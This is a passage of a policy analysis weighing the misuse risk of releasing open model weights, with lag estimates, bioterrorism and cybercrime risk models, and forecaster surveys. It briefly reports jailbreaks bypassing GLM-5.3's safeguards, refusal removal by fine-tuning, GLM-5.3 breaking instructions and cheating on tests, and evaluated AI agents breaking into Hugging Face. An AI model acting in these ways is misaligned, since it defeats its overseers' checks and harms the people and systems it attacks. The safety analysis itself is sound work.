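For a developer at the closed frontier, the lag is a first estimate of how long a substitute would take to appear. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from nearly seven months earlier, but AISI considers this weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests.

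Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. If a release adds 0.4 points of misuse risk a year until a substitute appears, it adds a total of 0.27 points at the middle of that range, eight months, and 0.18 points at the middle of the newer range.

Other measures disagree about the size of the gap and whether it is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI reported an overall lag of four months in May 2026, up from about three months in October 2025. A US government evaluation put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The choice of test explains part of the spread. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, so a four-month lag on public tests could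 be closer to eight.

Most of these figures are also backward-looking. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one general index 3.4 months after a closed model first reached that score. By then, the best closed model scored 60. A developer deciding whether to release that model's weights needs to know how long it will take an open model to reach 60. After a sudden advance by closed models, that wait could be much longer than the measured lag. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

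*Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from commercial release. Estimates of lag start from the models that developers disclose, so they miss any lead that a laboratory has in private. If a company uses a model internally for four months before announcing it, a public lag of five months is actually a lag of nine.

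This matters more for ΔC than for ΔM. The misuse risk that a release adds depends on how soon attackers could get the same ability elsewhere, while the risk of concentration depends more on how far the leading laboratories' insiders are ahead of everyone else. Publishing a model that those laboratories have already surpassed may do little to narrow that lead.

### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). K3 scored 1668 on a test of practical work by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026), between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (1600) and its newer Fable 5 (1760).

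If a developer had a closed model about as good as Opus 4.8, keeping its weights private in early July still kept people from having an open model that good. By the end of the month they could download K3 instead, so withholding the weights achieved much less for most purposes. Both ΔM and ΔC had shrunk towards zero, although the developer's own model had not changed.

K3 was a much poorer substitute in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 on 41 known software flaws. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the leading closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models.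 Withholding one of those models therefore still denied attackers capabilities they couldn't download elsewhere. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes the analyst Ryan Fedasiuk as saying that K3 had overturned the belief in a lag of six to eight months behind the US, which may be fair for general ability but not for cybersecurity.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot's alleged distillation of Fable could explain why K3 lags further in hacking than in general skills. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so copying would have transferred general skills but few hacking ones. If so, closed developers partly control the lag, because the access they sell helps others build open substitutes. But the evidence is circumstantial, and Moonshot may have just given K3 less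 practice at hacking.

Z.ai trained its next model, GLM-5.3, specifically to find software flaws. When it announced the model on 14 August, it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In a comparison reported in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. On that measure, withholding Mythos had kept its abilities from the public for less than five months. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders Anthropic gave access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in that time. Anthropic benefits commercially if people think open rivals are dangerous, but the episode is still a fair example of how withholding a model can give defenders time to prepare. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3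 further behind on a broader index.

National policy has the same limit. K3 appeared a month after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026). Clark (2026) argues in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies whose services authorities can control, and that open models like K3 completely change this. He is right about any law that binds only American developers. While Chinese companies keep releasing weights, such a law can delay public access to a given capability by some months, but it can't produce the general closure in the table above. If Beijing stopped those releases, an American decision to withhold a model could matter for years.

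## Estimating the added risk of biological catastrophe

No terrorist has yet started an epidemic, so any estimate of ΔM for biology must come from models and forecasts. The most detailed public model is in Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI. It covers lone attackers and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic, meaning one that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. It leaves out states, larger terrorist groups and weapons such as anthrax that do not spread from person to person, so Righetti regards the result as more of a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

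### Righetti's model, factor by factor

Righetti sorts potential attackers into three groups by education and counts only people who could afford the equipment. The model multiplies the size of each group by the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also handle practical problems such as avoiding the police, and the share who would try in a given year. The table gives the central estimates and shows which ones capable AI would change.

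| Factor | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20%, rising to 40% | 1%, rising to 11% | 0.1%, rising to 1% |
| Could also overcome practical obstacles | About 65% | About 26% | About 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million, rising to 0.06 | 0.01 per million, rising to 0.02 |

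"Capable AI" here means a system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a known virus within three months. A panel of national security judges also rates the attack plans that graduates write with its help as satisfactory.

On these figures, about 89,000 people could make and use a virus without such AI, and about 981,000 could with it. Righetti estimates that a virus released by one of them would have a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average. By these estimates, the AI raises the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try.

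The evidence is strongest for the number of people and the severity of epidemics, and weakest for the share who would try. Past cases of bioterrorism suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year. If attempts were as common as publicly known plots against American presidents, the rate would be about 0.1. Righetti's figure of 0.03 lies between the two, but police and intelligence agencies may know of cases that never became public.

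The share of graduates who would try an attack matters a great deal because its effect multiplies with that of skill. If AI raised graduates' laboratory success to 10% and changed nothing else, the risk model's central estimate would stay below 10,000 deaths a year. If one graduate in a million tried each year but skill stayed the same, it would stay below 33,000. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000. So an AI model that led more people to try by making an attack look feasible would be much more dangerous than its effect on skill alone suggests.

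Impatience, by contrast, reduces the added risk. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. To add much risk, AI would have to make novices competent within about three to six months, which is harder than helping the few who would persist for years.

The central estimate of deaths rises from about 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000). It would be about 50,000 if AI also helped attackers find more dangerous viruses. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their medians were somewhat lower, with the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and annual deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the reviewers had read Righetti's draft before answering. Even after reading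 the same draft, some of them gave 90% ranges that did not overlap.

### Why the mean is four times the median

The 14,000 is the median of the simulations, although Righetti calls it "expected deaths". Break-even calculations need the mean. If the result follows a lognormal distribution with that median and the reported range of 1,200 to 305,000, the mean is about 58,000 deaths a year. Righetti does not give this figure. It is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), with a σ of about 1.68 calculated from the range.

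The same calculation turns the baseline median of 2,000 into a mean of about 8,000. Capable AI therefore adds about 50,000 deaths a year on average, compared with the 12,000 Righetti gets by subtracting the medians. The higher figure is closer to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 deaths a year. A rough check also supports the 50,000 figure. The mean probability of an epidemic with capable AI, calculated the same way, is about 2.6% a year, and 2.6% of 2.5 million deaths is 65,000.

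The reviewers also look less optimistic on this measure. Their median of 8,000 is just over half of Righetti's, but their wider range (550 to 250,000) implies a mean of about 45,000.

About half of the 58,000 comes from the worst 5% of cases, so the mean depends heavily on the part of the distribution supported by the least evidence. Someone who thinks Righetti's upper limit is too high should lower it and recalculate the mean rather than use the median.

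### How much of the rise closed weights would prevent

The risk that open weights add is how much more likely a catastrophe is when developers can't enforce safeguards on capable models than when they can. Righetti instead compares a world with capable AI to a world without it, so those figures don't isolate the effect of a release.

A survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* comes closest to measuring that gap. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, the figure rose to 1.25%. It then fell to 0.4% if two safeguards were in place:

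- Frontier models had to have closed weights and protection against jailbreaking, meaning tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Companies that make DNA to order had to screen their customers and orders.

So capable AI adds 0.95 percentage points a year to the risk without the safeguards and 0.1 with both. Based on the survey, open weights add at most the 0.85-point difference, and the true figure must be smaller because DNA screening accounts for some of that difference. If closed weights account for half of it, open weights add about 0.4 points a year. Closing the weights would add little protection if screening would stop most attackers whatever model they used, but safeguards on models matter more if governments fail to require screening.

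The experts were also judging a rule for every frontier model, not one developer's decision.

Another of the survey's forecasts needs more caution. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. Most respondents expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

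Taken literally, that result should have raised the forecast for 2028 fivefold. But when the institute later surveyed a different panel about a similar outbreak, the median was still 0.3%. The two panels may simply have disagreed, but it seems more likely that people find a high test score less alarming once a model has achieved it and no attack has followed. Forecasts that depend on test scores are therefore a poor guide to ΔM.

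### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

A better test is whether AI helps people do the work. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

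Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them reached almost every intermediate step. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

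So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. For the core tasks, the 95% range extends to a 2.6-fold improvement, which would have raised the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial therefore can't quite exclude the 10-point rise in Righetti's first test, though it makes such a rise look unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

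The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and no police to avoid, which made the work easier. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined attacker might spend much longer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, because later models and better tools could help more.

The trial is still good evidence about open weights. With the classifiers off, participants had roughly the same help as someone running an equally capable open model. Because the other group had no AI, the trial measured the whole effect of AI, which should be at least as large as the part that comes from releasing weights.

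### How forecasters responded to the trial

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, forecasting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters forecast 8% and 16%. This is a reason to be wary of expert surveys on this subject, including the one on safeguards, where most respondents were biologists or biosecurity specialists.

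Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an attack or an accident, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

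These are small changes after such a large error, perhaps because much of the risk the forecasters had in mind came from accidents and trained biologists, not novices with AI. But if a future trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

The forecasters didn't expect anything like that soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Linear interpolation between their other answers suggests that an 11% success rate would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk. However, forecasters have underestimated progress on biology tests before, and they may be doing so again.

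### How the sceptical case has held up

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) argues that the evidence did not justify the alarm about AI and biological attacks. It reviewed four early studies of whether language models help people plan such an attack. One suggested a serious danger but did not compare AI with the internet. Two others made that comparison, with 45 and 100 participants, and found that AI gave no statistically significant help. In the fourth, Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from one of its models but gave too little detail to judge whether it was significant.

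Peppin and colleagues also point out that obtaining information is only an early step towards an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and by some estimates only 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access. They therefore want studies of the whole chain, from the intention to attack to the release of a biological agent. Several of them worked at Cohere and Mistral, which publish model weights, but others worked at universities and independent institutes.

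The claim that models add little to what people can find online has become less convincing since the paper first appeared. Within months, o3 matched top virologists on questions about practical laboratory problems. The early null results were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Even with 153 participants, the Active Site trial would probably have missed a doubling in the odds of success, and the earlier studies were smaller and tested only planning.

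But the trial supports the main sceptical argument, because models that beat experts on written tests did not enable more novices to complete the work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes a similar point about tests in general. Models are reaching the top scores even on tests of practical laboratory knowledge, but these tests leave out the physical obstacles sceptics consider most important.

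Righetti tries to model the whole chain, as Peppin and colleagues wanted, and finds a real but modest risk at the AI capabilities of early 2025. The model's estimate of 89,000 capable people is about three times the sceptics' 30,000, but that difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how many of them would try. The larger disagreement is over how quickly better AI models will help people turn knowledge into practical skill.

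### What open models can do in 2026

Open models now also score far above human experts on the virology test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the American company's first open-weight model, reports these scores:

| | Virology Capabilities Test |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 56.4% |
| Inkling 1T | 55.5% |
| Beam | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% |

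Expert virologists averaged 22.1% when the test's developers gave it to them. On a separate test about human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, compared with 31% for experts. Beam refuses or deflects 88.9% of harmful requests on average, though users can remove this behavior with further training.

These scores affect ΔM in two ways. First, people can probably already download models with at least as much biological knowledge as those in the Active Site trial, so the trial's reassuring result may no longer apply to the best open models. Second, the models already available raise the baseline, so a new model that only matches GLM-5.2 in biology adds almost no risk. All five models score within six points of each other in virology, so several substitutes are available.

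Test scores can't show whether a stronger model's advantage would help a novice in a laboratory, so repeating the trial with a 2026 model would be more useful than running more tests.

### Low, middle and high estimates of ΔM

The evidence can be combined into an estimate for a model that is clearly better at biology than any open one. The added risk for each year without a comparable open model is

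> rise in epidemic risk if AI is capable enough × chance that this model is × share of the rise that closed weights would prevent × share of epidemics that kill a million people

The low estimate of the rise is 0.4 points, the amount Parry and colleagues' forecasters would add after a trial in which AI made success five times as likely. The middle estimate is 1 point, close to the 0.95 points in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey and the 0.9-point difference between Righetti's medians. The high estimate is 2.3 points, the difference between the means implied by Righetti's ranges.

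No study measures the chance that a model is capable enough. The low estimate of 5% assumes that the Active Site result still holds for much better models. The high estimate of 75% assumes that expert-level knowledge soon gives novices practical skill. The share that closed weights would prevent is also a judgement, since it depends on how well closed models resist jailbreaking and how widely governments require DNA screening. The last factor is about a half in every case, because Righetti's range for the deaths in an epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, and the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about a million.

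| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in annual epidemic risk | 0.4 points | 1 point | 2.3 points |
| Chance that the model is capable enough | 5% | 25% | 75% |
| Share that closed weights would prevent | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Share of epidemics that kill a million | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **Added risk per year** | 0.0025 points | 0.06 points | 0.65 points |
| **ΔM if a comparable open model appears in six months** | 0.001 points | 0.03 points | 0.3 points |
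| **ΔM if none appears for ten years** | 0.025 points | 0.6 points | 6 points |

The high estimate is about 260 times the low one. The chance that the model is capable enough contributes most to that gap. It differs by a factor of 15 between the two estimates, and better trials could narrow that difference. The estimates leave out larger terrorist groups and states, which would raise them, and any use of the released model to develop vaccines or detect outbreaks, which would lower them. The ten-year figures assume that the annual risk stays constant, but it could rise as people build better tools around the model, or fall as defences improve.

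The expected value can be well above the middle column. If someone gives the middle case a probability of 80% and the low and high cases 10% each, the mean is about 0.115 points a year, nearly twice the middle estimate, and more than half of it comes from the high case. At that mean, ΔM would be about 0.06 points if a comparable open model were due in six months, and a little over 1 point if none were due for ten years.

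## Estimating cyber harm and whether attackers or defenders gain more

The biological estimates left out how defenders might use a released model. That omission would be serious in cybersecurity, because people fixing software need to find its flaws just as much as people attacking it do. The offence-defence balance describes which side gains more when both get the same capability. If defenders gain more, the cyber part of ΔM is negative and release reduces cyber harm.

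### What decides the balance

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Its answer depends mainly on whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can turn it into protection that people use.

Attackers might develop a capability themselves, get it from one another, or wait for someone else to publish it. Publication most helps attackers who have the skill to use a capability but not to develop it. For model weights, these are people who can run a model but cannot afford to train one. A state with its own AI laboratory gains much less. As models do more of the work on their own, using them takes less skill, so more potential attackers can use each release.

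Defenders gain only if a fix is possible, somebody devises it, and people adopt it. The table applies these conditions to examples that Shevlane and Dafoe discuss.

| Threat | Can defenders devise a fix? | How does the fix reach people? |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Usually, often within weeks | Often through automatic updates |
| Flaw in master-key locks | Only by replacing the system | Building by building |
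| Fraud using a faked voice | Partly, because people recognise each other by voice | Through changes in habits |
| New virus | Sometimes, but HIV still has no vaccine | After testing, manufacture and distribution |
| Nuclear weapon | Not adequately | Does not apply |

A released model could help defenders more in software but attackers more in biology, because an epidemic can cross the world in weeks, while even the Covid-19 vaccines, the fastest ever developed, took most of a year. Shevlane and Dafoe thought software unusually favourable to defenders, but tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, because AI can imitate people and social habits are harder to change than code.

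Software is less favourable than the table suggests, because many people install updates late or never. Anthropic attributes a large fraction of real-world cyber harm to publicly known flaws that only some device owners have patched. A patch can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was.

### When more searching helps defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled what happens when both sides get better at finding flaws. Suppose a system has N flaws, attackers find A of them at random, and defenders independently find and fix D. The number that attackers can still use is

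> A × (N − D) / N

If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers are left with 9 that defenders missed. If each side finds 50, attackers are left with 25, but if each finds 90, attackers are left with 9 again. Better tools on both sides therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, once defenders have found most of the flaws.

The same formula can compare ways of releasing a model. The figures below are invented.

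| Who has the model | Attackers find | Defenders find | Usable flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Selected defenders | 10 | 60 | 4 |
| Everyone, but few extra defenders use it | 60 | 60 | 24 |
| Everyone, and many extra defenders use it | 60 | 90 | 6 |

If many more defenders use the model, releasing it is better than withholding it from both attackers and defenders, but worse than giving it only to selected defenders. Release would match selective access only if defenders found about 93 of the 100 flaws.

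These figures assume that every flaw a defender finds gets fixed everywhere. If only 70% of the fixes reach users in time, the last row rises from 6 usable flaws to 22, while the first row barely changes. Release beats keeping the model from both sides only if at least about 94% of fixes reach users in time. Similarly, Commey counts early access for selected defenders as useful only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

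Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. Releasing one model to everyone might have that effect, since attackers and defenders would be searching with the same tool. But developers keep writing software with new flaws, which makes it harder for defenders to find most of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, and expected it to favour defenders in the long run only if their tools find flaws faster than developers introduce them.

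### Putting cyber harm in dollars

The cyber part of *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, by Anterola and colleagues, estimates the yearly harm from each kind of attack in dollars by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. For ransomware against large companies, for example, 50,000 attempts a year with a 50% success rate and $4 million in harm per success come to $100 billion. AI adds another 5,000 attempts with a 60% success rate, which raises the yearly harm by $12 billion.

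The starting estimate is that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, including spending on defence, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

They then estimate how much cyber harm a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add through a public API, and double that for open weights.

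| Kind of attack | Harm without AI, per year | Added through a public API | Added with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, fraud, common malware and ransomware against small firms | $260 billion | $49.7 billion | $99.3 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against larger firms | $150 billion | $18 billion | $36 billion |
| Attacks on well-defended organisations and their suppliers | $60 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
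| Attacks on critical infrastructure or a whole nation | $30 billion | $0.01 billion | $0.02 billion |
| **Total** | **$500 billion** | **$67.9 billion** | **$135.8 billion** |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under a public API (1 divided by 67.9). Across the 90% range for the baseline, the target runs from 0.7% to 7%. Anterola and colleagues take the $1 billion from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, and they acknowledge that an annual total is different. Because $1 billion is only 0.2% of the baseline, many widely used tools that criminals find useful might also fail this test.

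Anterola and colleagues assumed the factor of 2 for open weights, along with the attack volumes and success rates, to illustrate their method, and they describe the release factors as "uncited author priors". Their paper therefore gives no evidence that publishing weights doubles the harm. It shows which measurements would settle that question, such as how often banned or unvetted people bypass a provider's checks.

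The 60% success rate is another weak input. It is based on Mythos Preview completing six out of ten simulated attacks on a company network. AISI, which runs the simulation, notes that it has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiplied the estimated chances of success at each stage of an attack, they got 8.4%. They do not resolve the sevenfold difference between the two rates. At the lower rate, the $18 billion in the second row would be about $2.5 billion.

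The calculation also assumes no benefit to defenders. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm in the first row, the public-API total would fall to $43.1 billion. Anterola and colleagues think defenders' AI is most mature against these common attacks, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe would expect fraud to be especially hard to stop because it exploits ordinary trust. Both could be right, since an email company can update its filters quickly but can't stop its customers from trusting a scammer. Large email companies can also build or buy their own AI, so open weights would add little to this part of the defence.

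Most of the added harm depends little on how capable the model is. By the same method, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion through a public API, nearly all of it from common crime. If the best existing open model were at that level and a developer published one as capable as Mythos Preview, the new release would add $36 billion a year to the harm from open models, far less than the $135.8 billion in the table. If a substitute were due in six months, the release would add $18 billion in total.

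### From cybercrime to catastrophe

Little of this harm belongs in ΔM, which covers only events comparable to a million deaths. Ordinary cybercrime is instead subtracted from the ordinary benefits, B. Extra crime costing $18 billion would more than cancel ordinary benefits worth $10 billion. If a misuse catastrophe is equivalent to $10 trillion, as in the earlier illustration, that $18 billion is equivalent to a 0.18 percentage point increase in misuse risk. At the lower success rate, the equivalent increase would be only about 0.025 points.

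The largest attacks that Anterola and colleagues consider cost $10 billion each, a thousandth of the cost of a $10 trillion catastrophe. They assume 12 attempts a year with a 10% success rate, or 1.2 successes a year. This looks too high. The 2017 NotPetya attack, often called the costliest ever, did about $10 billion of damage, so one such attack a decade seems closer to the record.

A crude extrapolation from this gives an estimate of ΔM. If attacks a thousand times as large are a thousand times as rare, one $10 billion attack a decade implies a 0.01% chance of a $10 trillion attack each year. A release that doubled the rate would add 0.01 percentage points a year, compared with 0.06 in the middle biological estimate. If the starting rate were the one Anterola and colleagues assume, the same release would add 0.12 points a year.

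Nobody has data on cyberattacks that large, and the true figure could lie outside this range. Restoring computers from backups may limit the damage, but a long failure of power or water systems could kill many people before repairs were complete. If release helps defenders protect those systems more than it helps attackers reach them, this part of ΔM is negative.

### What GLM-5.3 changed

Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that nobody could keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people any longer. This was slightly premature, because Kimi K3, released in July, was still far behind the leading closed models at building exploits. GLM-5.3 came much closer in August, so it has become the main test of how open weights affect cybersecurity.

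In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 seemed relatively better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but came behind both on a test of building exploits, according to Axios. That pattern is good for defenders, who need to find flaws but seldom need to exploit them. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks, but that it also broke instructions and cheated to get correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Scores on tests that allow such cheating may therefore overstate its skill.

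In Anthropic's assessment, published on 29 September, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious people could do, though they acknowledged that defenders would benefit too. CAISI's assessment, published twelve days earlier, also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

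The bypass rates are of limited use for judging open weights, because a determined attacker could remove the refusals with further training even if the rates were much lower. The tests do show that casual attackers can get past the refusals without that training. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training carries over to private copies.

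Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result and was grading its own product's safeguards. Its critics have interests as well. Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, runs Nvidia, which sells the chips used to run them. A Newsroom America article (2026) presents Huang and Amodei as opponents in the dispute and notes that both sides have a lot of money at stake. CAISI's finding is useful because it does not depend on either company. Anyone can also download GLM-5.3 and repeat Anthropic's tests on it.

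The strongest reply to Anthropic came on 6 October, when Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is reasonable evidence against an immediate surge of disasters, but much weaker evidence against a gradual rise, because a victim usually can't tell which model an attacker used, and no provider has logs of a model running on a private computer.

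Lambert was less confident by the end of the month. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he wrote that a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, nicknamed "Black October", was when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. He also thought the strain on emergency responders looked like "the system working", because it came from people rushing to patch the flaws.

The October disclosures are poor evidence about open weights in particular. One of the most serious, PHP2Shell, affected PHP, the programming language behind many websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) says researchers reported the underlying flaws after audits that used closed models from OpenAI and Google. Closed models helped defenders find the flaws, and website owners then had to install the fix before attackers could exploit them.

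### Cheaper attacks and cheaper defence

Open models may also change the balance between attackers and defenders by making each attempt cheaper. AISI matched each open model with an older closed model of similar ability on short tasks, then compared their costs at the developers' advertised prices. The last column covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open model and closed comparison | One long simulated attack | One solved short task |
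|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |

GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much per solved task as its closed counterpart, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about 2% as much as its own. The cost figures for simulated long attacks are less useful because they cover a fixed amount of computing, whether or not the attack succeeds. V4-Pro got less far than Opus 4.5 in those simulations, so it loses some of its cost advantage on hard tasks. AISI ran the open models through other providers, whose prices may differ, and someone running a private copy has to buy or rent the hardware.

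The calculation by Anterola and colleagues assumes that attackers would make between 2% and 20% more attempts if each attempt were cheaper. Those figures could be far too low if AI is the main cost of an attack, or about right if attackers spend most of their money on other things. Low prices also matter to defenders, who have to check all their software, while an attacker needs only one way in. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program might be able to pay $6 for a check but not $15, and might run many more checks at 28 cents.

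### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known case of an open model helping defenders came after agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack records, so Hugging Face's staff finished the work with an open model on their own computers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the break-in.

This is direct evidence that controlled access has a drawback the dollar calculation leaves out. A filter that blocks attackers can also block the people cleaning up after them, since both need to discuss the same malicious code. Running the model privately also lets the victim avoid sending another company records of the attack, which may contain passwords and customer data.

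But the case can't show how often this happens, or how much damage the refusals would have done if no open model had been available. Most victims of an attack, unlike Hugging Face, are not specialist AI companies with the staff and hardware to run a large model. Closed developers might also fix the problem without publishing weights. OpenAI and Anthropic already let registered organisations use their most capable cyber models, and a faster way to approve victims in an emergency could have met the same need.

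The incident also provides little evidence about releasing a stronger model. Hugging Face could already download a model good enough to analyse the records, so it would have got the same help if developers had withheld everything more capable. A case would count in favour of a new release only if it involved defensive work that existing open models could not do.

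## Estimating the ordinary benefits of open weights

The ordinary benefits of release, B, are hard to measure because most of the good a model does comes from people using it, and a developer can let people use a model without publishing its weights. B should include only the benefits of release beyond those that cheap, controlled access to the same model would provide.

| Benefit | How to put it in money | What controlled access could already provide |
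|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | What users would otherwise pay, minus what they pay now | The same price, if the developer sells access at cost |
| Competition | The fall in rivals' prices times what their customers buy | Some of it, since a cheap service also competes |
| Private and local use | The most users would pay to keep their data in-house | A contract that forbids the provider to keep data |
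| Adaptation | Extra earnings or savings from the adapted model | Fine-tuning on the developer's terms |
| Scientific research | What researchers would pay for access, plus the value of their findings | Free use of the model, but no study of its weights |

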